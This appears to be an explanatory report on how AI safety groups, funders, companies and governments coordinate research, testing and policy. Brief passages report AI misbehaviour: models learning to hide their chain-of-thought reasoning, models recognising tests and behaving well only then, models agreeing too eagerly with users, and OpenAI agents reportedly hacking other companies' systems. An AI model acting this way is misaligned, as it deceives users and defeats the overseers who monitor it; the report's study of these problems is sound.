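A list of finished work does not stop two groups from spending a year on the same question, because it appears too late. A method of dividing work that leaves rewards unchanged relies on the groups' goodwill. Even a good method is of little use if it ends when its founder changes jobs.

### Surveys of the field

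*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the small research firm Arb Research, is the most detailed survey of technical research. Coefficient Giving paid for the review, the third in an annual series. It sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 "research agendas", or lines of work that may involve many organisations.

According to Arb's *Methodology* page, the team collected more than 3,000 links from preprint searches, two forums, other people's reading lists and the papers of about 120 researchers. A language model removed links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas, but it left out too much, so the team went back to a more lightly filtered list and sorted it by hand. They spent about two hours on each agenda. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

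A group choosing a question can use the review to see where others are working. It lists 44 outputs on sparse autoencoders and related methods, from a year in which the DeepMind team moved away from them. It lists six on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person find the truth, and 22 on controlling models that may have harmful aims. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on controlling such models up to July 2024, but their count covers different organisations from the review's.

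The review also has a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive, which may save a newcomer from repeating a failed attempt. The review covers only public work, and the team admits that it mostly captures research that is easy to write up as a paper. It can help readers find out whom to ask about unfinished projects, but they have to contact those people themselves.

Some entries were wrong. A reader from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that the three outputs listed for it had correct links but invented titles. A critique listed beside them did not seem to exist. The reader suspected that a language model had made them up. The team told another reader that people had written the whole review and that models had only done specific tasks. A survey with two hours per entry will contain mistakes, and the newcomers it is meant to help are the most likely to miss them.

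Groups have duplicated even the work meant to reduce duplication. *Methodology* lists 18 other reviews and taxonomies, and its list is incomplete. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI published *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, and a reader replied that their own team had done something similar the year before.

Not all of this is waste, because the 18 serve different people. They include directories of organisations, reading lists, academic surveys and funders' descriptions of what they want to support. But several teams have collected and sorted many of the same papers, and if they all rely on public sources, they will miss the same private work. The count of staff and spending that MATS commissioned in 2026 also relied almost entirely on public information.

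Arb has published its code and its 3,300 candidate links, so the next team could start from those. That team may prefer to write a new survey, since correcting someone else's would not put its members' names on it.

The team is thinking of updating the review continuously instead of once a year. That would help readers find new papers sooner, though it would not show them unpublished ones. Continuous updating would also need steady funding. Arb estimates that the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the number of papers to sort would double in about four years.

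### A bibliography for all existential risks

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk built a partly automated bibliography, the Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA). It covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and other risks.

Each month, the system searches an academic database for new publications that contain certain terms. Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and mark which publications are relevant. A neural network learns from their choices and predicts which of the rest are relevant. Gorm Shackelford and colleagues reported in 2020 that 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts in the first ten months.

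The network saves time, but someone has to set the threshold for including a paper. A low threshold gives readers a long list with many useless entries, while a high one excludes papers that use unfamiliar terms, which a specialist is least likely to find alone.

TERRA is most useful for finding research outside one's own subject. Someone studying how to feed people after a nuclear war may not know about research on volcanic winters, and rarely meets the people doing it. TERRA is less useful for AI safety, because much of that research first appears in forum posts that academic databases do not cover. Journal articles are also a poor guide to current work, since they often appear a year or more after the work began.

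### The Singapore Consensus

In 2025, Singapore's government tried to get AI safety researchers to agree on what to work on. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) published the resulting list of technical research priorities as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and professors from Beijing, drafted "The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities". The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 existing sets of priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference on 26 April 2025. The organisers revised it over several rounds of comments and kept the points on which participants broadly agreed.

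The final list has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems already in use. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing. For example, Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing to sell aircraft, and AI companies might likewise share ways to measure risk.

The list is of limited use for dividing work because it does not assign questions to groups or set how many groups should work on each one. It is also so broad that most technical safety researchers could find their own work in it. Including only points of agreement made it easier for Chinese and American researchers to support the same document, but left out the disputes over which approaches are worth pursuing.

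No funder appears to have said publicly that it chose its grants from the 2025 list. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub promised in their invitation to a later workshop, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, that participants would influence priorities that "will guide funding and policy decisions across the world". Casper and Mindermann (2026) claim less in the updated edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, where they write that they hope it can inform research funding.

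Even a close match between grants and the list would not prove that anyone had followed it. The drafters started from the companies' and institutes' own plans, so those organisations would be working on many of the listed questions anyway. A better test would be whether a funder supported questions that were new to its plans after the list came out.

The organisers have at least continued to update it. More than 100 people from 13 countries met in May 2026 to revise it, and contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann added a fourth part on helping society withstand misuse and accidents, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a guide for policymakers that lists the most urgent research on seven subjects, from cyberattacks to loss of control. A funder could write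 a call for proposals from that guide much more easily than from the 2025 list.

### Calls for proposals

In a call for proposals, a funder states what it wants to pay for and invites groups to apply. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, issued one for technical AI safety that covered 21 research areas and offered about $40 million. Foresight Institute keeps the call for its *Secure AI Grant* open all year, reviews applications every three months and rejects any that fall outside four focus areas. Its staff read the proposals first and send the strong ones to technical advisers.

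Funders can use calls for proposals to increase what groups gain from working on a neglected question. In the earlier example, a fifth group joined a crowded question because it expected 13.4 per cent of the credit there and 10 per cent on an untried one. If a funder made the untried questions between 35 and 47 per cent more rewarding, only four groups would work on the crowded question, which is the best number. A smaller bonus would keep too many groups on it, and a larger one would draw too many away. Real funders do not know these numbers, but they can see how many applications each area attracts and adjust the next call.

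Funders also learn what groups plan to do before they do it. A funder who reads a hundred proposals may find three with nearly the same plan, and could offer to introduce the applicants. Applicants may be reluctant, since a rival could take the idea. The funder can still reduce duplication by supporting only one of the three, or by asking each to use a different method.

A funding call can cause crowding as well as prevent it. Several funders may read the same surveys, conclude that the same area is neglected, and all issue calls for it. Groups may also describe their existing work in the words of the call, leading the funder to believe it has opened up a new area when it is paying for work already under way.

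### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method

Grant officers can also duplicate each other's decisions. If two of them admire the same small group, they may both fund it and leave another good group with nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure that reduces this problem.

SFF appoints several people, called recommenders, to study the applications. Each estimates how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. They discuss their estimates and can change them. A computer program then distributes the money in small amounts, taking the recommenders in turn. Each amount goes to the applicant that the recommender values most at that point, counting what the others have already given. The donors' judgments of the recommenders determine how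 much money each one directs.

Suppose two recommenders each have $100,000. Both think that group X is the best choice for the first $100,000 but could do little with more, and that group Y is the next best. If they acted separately, X would get $200,000 and Y would get nothing. Under SFF's procedure, each gives $50,000 to X and then $50,000 to Y.

SFF favours applicants that one recommender is excited about over those that all of them mildly like. This helps unusual ideas, which a majority vote would often reject. But one mistaken recommender may also be enough to fund a harmful project, though the other recommenders can warn against it during the discussion.

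SFF's procedure coordinates its funders more than its grantees. Two applicants with similar plans may never find out about each other, and SFF's recommenders do not know what other funders will decide.

### The Alignment Project

Funders can also pool their money. The British AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It offered grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon contributed computing power. A researcher could therefore apply once instead of several times, and the partners would not unknowingly fund the same project twice.

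The programme published a detailed research agenda, which Arb includes in its list of other reviews but which, unlike most surveys, came with funding. The programme also aimed to attract mathematicians, economists and computer scientists new to alignment. If it succeeds, even work that overlaps with existing research may be a net gain, as in Hobbhahn's argument for new organisations.

When funders are separate, however, an applicant rejected by one can try another. Suppose each of three funders has a 30 per cent chance of recognising that an unfamiliar proposal is good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one recognises it is 66 per cent. If they pool their money and use one panel that is no better than any of them, the chance is 30 per cent. Pooling therefore increases the risk that a good unfamiliar proposal goes unfunded, unless the panel is much better informed or some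 money stays outside the pool.

### Shared offices, fellowships and workshops

Researchers often learn about each other's unfinished work by talking. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI rent desks to researchers from many groups, who have lunch together and attend each other's talks. A researcher who mentions a new experiment may learn that someone else in the office already tried it and it failed. Failed experiments seldom become papers, so she might not have found out any other way.

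Fellowships also connect groups. MATS places newcomers with mentors from companies, nonprofits and universities, and gathers them in the same building. Mentors choose most of the projects, so they can avoid giving two fellows the same project. Some fellows later join other organisations and keep their contacts.

Workshops do this for people who live far apart. In April 2026, about 200 people met for two days at the second annual conference on AI control, which Redwood Research helped organise. They reviewed what the field had built and where the gaps were.

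These methods are good at revealing work in progress, but only to the people present. Ten groups sharing a building make up 45 of the 2,415 possible pairs among the field's 70 technical organisations. Visitors and mutual friends spread the information somewhat further, but it probably does not reach many Chinese groups, or academics who do relevant work but do not think of it as AI safety. People who see each other every day may also come to share assumptions and drop the same ideas too early, as the fully connected doctors did in Zollman's model.

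Programmes that serve several groups can be hard to keep going. Lightcone Infrastructure closed a shared office in Berkeley that its tenants had found useful, because its staff were no longer sure that helping the whole community was good. They thought parts of the community might be speeding up AI development.

Nobody seems to have measured how much duplicated work these places prevent. It would be fairly easy to try. An office could ask its members every few months whether they had dropped or changed a project because of something they heard there, and ask similar researchers who work elsewhere the same question.

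### The joint paper on chains of thought

In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the British institute, Apollo Research, METR and other organisations jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many recent AI models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this reasoning and may notice that the model is planning something harmful.

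The paper warned that this opportunity could disappear. If developers train a model to produce reasoning that looks good, it may learn to hide what it is doing. New designs might also let models reason without words. The paper recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

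The researchers shared credit for one paper, although competition for credit could easily have produced several rival papers on this subject. Developers therefore got one set of recommendations, which their own employees had helped to write. However, the paper stated a position and involved no large new experiment to divide up. The researchers could not commit their employers to anything, and a company that found a more capable design with unreadable reasoning would still have a commercial reason to use it.

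Researchers took up the subject. Arb's 2025 review lists 17 outputs on monitoring chains of thought, some of which predate the paper, and Casper and Mindermann list keeping chains of thought readable and true to the model's actual reasoning as a priority for 2026. Interest was already growing when the paper appeared, so it is hard to say how much the paper added to it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

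In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies relaxed some of their usual safeguards to test how the models themselves behaved, and published their results in August.

Each company had developed its tests separately, so one company's tests could find problems that the other's had missed. For example, OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models declined far fewer but gave more false answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 were sometimes too eager to agree with users.

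The duplicated work in this exercise was useful because companies have much more reason to be lenient with their own products than with a rival's, though they may have a reason to be too harsh on a rival's. Publishing both sets of results together probably limited this harshness, because each company knew the other was about to publish too.

The models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release. OpenAI called its half of the exercise a "pilot" in the title listed in the *Shallow review*, and neither company had to repeat it. A permanent arrangement would have to protect trade secrets, and the rivals would have to trust each other even after one of them found something embarrassing.

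In September 2026, executives from six AI companies signed a voluntary document promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these evaluators have no uniform rules, depend on the companies for access and may have conflicts of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to be sure a result means much outside the test setting.

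### The network of government institutes

Government institutes have tried to develop common rules for testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, so the network includes fewer of the countries where leading AI developers are based than the Singapore Consensus does.

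The network began with a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested it and found that small differences in method could change the results, which was a good reason to duplicate some work on purpose. If each institute had tested a different model, they might have mistaken a difference in method for a difference between the models.

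In later rounds, the members divided the work. They tested models in ten languages, using their own speakers to check translations and answers. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), Singapore led the tests for leaked information and fraud, and Britain led those for cyberattacks. Smaller joint tests have continued. The web page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes one with South Korea on whether agents can do routine work without leaking data.

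After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Ten governments can agree more easily on how to measure AI than on how dangerous it is, so the change may have helped to keep the network together. It also gave members a narrower task. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote in an account of the meeting that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

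The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to first write down why they are running a test and exactly what they want to measure. They should then choose existing tests that fit this purpose, and check whether the questions are too easy or may have been in the model's training data. They should next decide how to ask the questions and score the answers, try to get the model's best performance if that is their aim, and record every change they make.

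According to the guide, two evaluators comparing results should always score answers in the same way, but they can ask the questions differently when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. A prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is.

But the guide covers only existing automated tests, most of which measure what models can do. It leaves out several of the tests most relevant to existential risk: deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, measures of how much a model helps a novice, and measures of how a model tends to behave. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

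Members also divided up some of the questions they could not yet answer. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three of the resulting papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems, which may include filters and other software as well as a model. Canada's wrote about what evaluators should publish, and France's wrote about what to test first when time and money are short. Short papers are much easier to divide, though, than the testing of a new model under a deadline.

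### Shared methods and secret tests

Sharing tests can make them less reliable, because developers may train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. The models can then score well without being any safer or more capable. Canada's institute therefore recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but keeping sensitive data secret, such as questions on weapons or ways to get around safeguards.

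The American institute, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has taken a similar approach. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that the center developed with the company Scale AI. The test has 600 questions about work that could be either useful or dangerous, and Scale has tried it on about 30 models. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said governments need their own tests that models have never seen.

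If every government follows this advice, several institutes will write similar chemistry questions in secret. Some of that duplication is worthwhile, because a model that has learned one institute's questions may still fail another's. The institutes could reduce the waste by telling each other which subjects their tests cover without revealing the questions.

Agreement on methods carries a similar risk, because institutes that follow the same guide too closely are more likely to miss the same dangerous ability. Casper and Mindermann report that some models have begun to distinguish tests from ordinary use. If a model behaves well whenever it is given a familiar kind of test, every institute that uses that kind will get the same false reassurance.

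### Access to new models in 2026

Institutes can divide the testing of unreleased models only if the developers give them access. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed that the American and British institutes could test their models before release. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* also reports that Microsoft planned to work with other institutes through the network.

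This arrangement came under strain in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that neither company had confirmed the report. The institute had still been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

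Testing in sequence can avoid duplicated work. If the American institute tested a model first and shared its results, the British institute could concentrate on what those tests left uncertain. But developers want to release models quickly, so the second institute may get only a few days or may have to wait until after the release. Testing then can still find a dangerous ability, but too late to help prevent the release.

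In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of the American policy, while The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Britain appears to have regained access through direct talks with the American government and the companies, and neither report mentions the network. Smaller members, with less to offer in such talks, may find this harder.

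Narayan said he was confident the access would continue. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

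## Attempts to speak to governments jointly

Research groups have tried to address governments together, hoping that officials will take more notice of many groups than of one. They have signed open statements, written joint reviews of the evidence, joined umbrella bodies, and formed coalitions for or against particular laws. How much the groups have to agree on first largely determines what they can ask for.

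### Four open statements

People can sign an open statement without joining an organisation or paying anything, so a statement can gather thousands of names in a few days. They only have to agree with the text. A short, general text attracts more signatories than a detailed one, but gives officials less to act on.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared a month later and gathered more than 100,000 signatures.

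AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, and later had 1,386.

| Statement | What signatories had to agree on | What they asked governments to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Nothing specific | Britain held a summit on AI safety that autumn |
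| Red lines, 2025 | Some uses and behaviours of AI are unacceptable everywhere | Agree on the red lines, and how to enforce them, by the end of 2026 | No sign of an agreement by early December 2026 |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Nobody should build superintelligence yet | Ban its development until scientists and the public support it | No ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The world may need a way to slow down AI research | Support an international effort to develop the tools for this | A voluntary agreement on companies' internal controls |

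The 2023 statement drew signatures from people with opposite plans because it did not specify what to do. Both someone who wanted to halt AI development and the head of a company racing to build more powerful models could sign it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September. But officials could agree with the statement without changing any policy, and the interest that ChatGPT had already aroused might have led to the British summit anyway.

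The organisers of the Global Call, who included the French think tank CeSIA, set a deadline but left governments to choose the red lines. CeSIA staff had argued earlier that red lines would appeal even to rival states, because all of them want to avoid the worst disasters and because rivals had cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation during the Cold War. They also admitted that most existing red lines were too vague to put into practice.

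The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a specific policy, a ban on developing superintelligence. It drew support from a wider political range than the 2023 statement, with signatories from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Presidents Obama and Biden. But the heads of the largest AI companies, who would have to obey the ban, did not sign it, though several had signed the 2023 statement.

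### The wording of *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees of competing AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier* because it asks for very little. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories single out the automation of AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors, because it could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results.

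thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the drafters got as much as they could without losing important names. They asked for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, wrote of "pacing" development instead of pausing it, and did not spell out the danger of extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the result.

The signatories' comments show that they still disagree about a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, people must coordinate to slow the race. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if it were international. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the companies to start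 designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Only a small share of employees signed. A launch-day count reproduced by thezvi, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put it at 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. These figures do not measure opposition to the statement, because the organisers seem to have focused on senior people and many others may never have seen it.

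Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the wording hides what the signatories fear. He suspected that readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean dealing with AI agents that break into other companies' computers, while some signatories meant AI systems that could replace humanity. He also disliked the opening promise of a better future, given that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is closer to 2 per cent or 90 per cent. thezvi agreed that the text was ambiguous on purpose, but thought the ambiguity was worth the support it brought.

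The ambiguity mattered more once people discussed what to do. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, takes pacing to mean testing models for longer before release while companies keep developing them as fast as before. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count such delays as pacing, because they don't slow the growth of AI's abilities. It adds that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. Two officials could therefore both promise to support pacing with opposite policies in mind.

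Much activity followed the statement, but little of it matched the request. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. On 29 September, several leading companies signed an accord at the White House. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists their promises: internal controls, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to act on the auditors' reports. None of these provides a way to slow development across the industry. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation.

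Altman might have supported pacing even without the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revealed only a week earlier that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had affected him "viscerally".

A joint statement can also alarm people outside the group. According to Observer, China voiced concern that American AI leaders were coordinating their calls for a slowdown to stop it from catching up. The companies did not act jointly on every issue. Willison (2026) describes an industry letter about open-weight models, published earlier the same month, that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic set out its own position three days later.

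### How experts write about what they disagree on

The *International AI Safety Report* seeks agreement on an account of the evidence, which experts can reach even when they cannot agree on a conclusion. Governments backed the idea at Britain's summit in November 2023 and chose Bengio to lead the work. He brought together 96 experts for the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel.

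A team of researchers writes the chapters. The panel and outside reviewers, including some from companies and campaign groups, then comment on the drafts. Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, so no government can remove a finding it dislikes. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of reports line by line. That gives governments more reason to stand by the text, but it takes longer and lets them bargain over the wording.

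The writers report the range of expert opinion instead of averaging it. The 2025 edition says that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI in the next several years, others consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. An official who read only an average would not learn how divided the experts were. Reporting the range also lets sceptics contribute without endorsing anyone else's fears.

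The writers recommend no policies because governments asked only for a summary of the science. Recommendations would also require them to agree on matters that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how much economic growth to give up for greater safety. Because the chapters contain no recommendations, supporters of an international halt and supporters of a national lead can both cite them.

The report does not help officials draft bills, though. The 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless rules, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Which mistake is worse depends on the policy. The report leaves governments to decide whether to act early or wait, so a government can welcome it and still do nothing.

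Writing with so many people is also slow. The team finished the 2025 edition in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. His team has since published shorter updates between the annual editions. It is hard to trace any law to the report, but other documents have drawn on it, including the Singapore Consensus.

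### A Chinese association with no staff

An umbrella body represents existing organisations, which have to agree on who speaks for them and roughly what to say. The China AI Safety and Development Association introduced itself internationally in Paris in February 2025, during an AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University and other leading Chinese institutions.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, studied how China's network of AI safety institutions formed. Other countries had set up AI safety institutes, and foreign officials wanted a Chinese institution to talk to. Several Chinese institutions were already working on AI safety, and the government would have had to choose one over the others to name a national institute. A group of well-connected Chinese experts instead brought the existing institutions together in a network that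 represents China abroad and advises the government at home. The researchers found the network's claim to have government support credible, although it is not a formal government body.

The association has no staff and almost no budget, so it poses no threat to its members, who keep their own researchers and funds. But unlike the British institute, it cannot test new models itself, and it relies on its members for any research. It also has little power to make them divide up the work. It has given foreign experts a Chinese counterpart, but China remains outside the international network of government institutes.

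American groups would find it harder to copy this arrangement. They have separate donors, and some campaign for bills that others oppose. Chinese institutions depend much more on the state, which gives them a stronger reason to stay aligned. An American umbrella body could still help officials find experts if it left its members free to disagree in public about legislation.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

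Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. They asked it to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to exchange information about AI risks. Experts and lawyers from its member companies then spent about a year working out what the companies could share, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

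The members signed the agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a company's systems
- dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or in developing biological weapons

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies. It did not publish how often members shared information or any example of a company changing a model as a result, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the exchange improves safety.

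Companies cooperate most readily when it also protects their profits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three rivals began using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers their models give. American officials have estimated that this costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit. It can also produce models without safeguards, which gives the companies a safety reason to cooperate.

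The Forum is better at passing information between companies than at speaking for them. When OpenAI wanted to tell Congress about distillation, it sent its own memo. The members compete for customers and want different laws, which limits what they could ask for through the Forum.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law also limits what companies can decide together. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those between competitors solely to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

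An AI company can decide on its own to delay a model that needs more testing, but if several companies agree to delay their models, a court might see the agreement as a limit on output, even if they acted out of fear for public safety. Holland & Knight suggests that companies would face less legal risk if they paid jointly for safety research but each set its own timetable.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, and the legal difficulty begins with the second:

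1. Each company gives independent evaluators access to its systems much like an employee's. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic promised to.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. For instance, a model that could hack well enough on its own would have to pass safety checks before anyone developed it further.
3. Democratic and non-democratic governments agree on limits and inspect each other's compliance.

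He recognised that companies would need the government's help with the second step, perhaps as a mediator or through waivers from antitrust law.

Officials have been reluctant to grant an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use the combination to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that companies need no exemption for genuine safety work because the law does not forbid it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both men.

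Antitrust law probably allows the Forum's members to exchange the information they do. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies stated that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. According to Mondaq, the same reasoning could cover weaknesses in AI models and reports of incidents, but not necessarily agreements on release dates, training budgets or the pace of development. New guidance from the agencies would not fully protect the companies, since private plaintiffs and states can also sue.

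The law on collaboration between competitors has been unclear for some time. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on it in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026. They had not issued one when the comment period closed in May. This uncertainty may already have limited safety work. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a legal analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from testing each other's unreleased models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only released ones.

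American courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, even for a law that would restrict competition. Companies that would risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to slow down can therefore ask Congress to require it of them all. This is one reason for employees to address *Pacing the Frontier* to the government instead of to their own managers.

The companies are also trying to write standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the industry regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. A shared standard would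 let them give officials one answer about what counts as safe enough. But a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it, as aicentral points out, so Ferguson's objection would still apply.

### The alliance against the 2025 moratorium

The broadest American coalition on AI formed to stop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans put into a large budget bill in the spring of 2025. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it, as did 260 state legislators from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors, labour unions, child-safety campaigners and AI safety groups also objected.

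These opponents had very different reasons. Child-safety campaigners worried about chatbots, while AI safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate the most advanced models. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Supporters of the moratorium offered her a five-year version that exempted some laws on performers and children. She accepted it, then changed her mind a day later under pressure from other opponents. The Senate passed her amendment to remove the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

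The opponents could jointly ask senators to delete the clause without agreeing on what states should do with the power they kept. Leicht describes the alliance as very good at mobilising people against a hands-off policy on AI, but says its members agree little on substance and that it would be hard to redirect to another purpose.

Blocking a proposal takes less agreement than writing one. Suppose a bill affects four subjects, and each of five groups has a 40 per cent chance of finding the bill's effect on any one subject unacceptable, with every judgement independent of the others. A group opposes the bill if it finds even one effect unacceptable, which happens 87 per cent of the time, so all five groups oppose it 50 per cent of the time. A group supports the bill only if it accepts all four effects, which happens 13 per cent of the time, so the chance that all five support it is about 1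 in 27,000.

The result depends on how much the bill covers. A bill that affected only one subject would have an 8 per cent chance of support from all five groups and a 1 per cent chance of opposition from all five. The moratorium covered almost every kind of state AI law, so it gave almost every group a reason to object. Real groups can also bargain, drop clauses and accept things they dislike, which makes writing a law easier than in the example, and Congress does pass laws with broad support.

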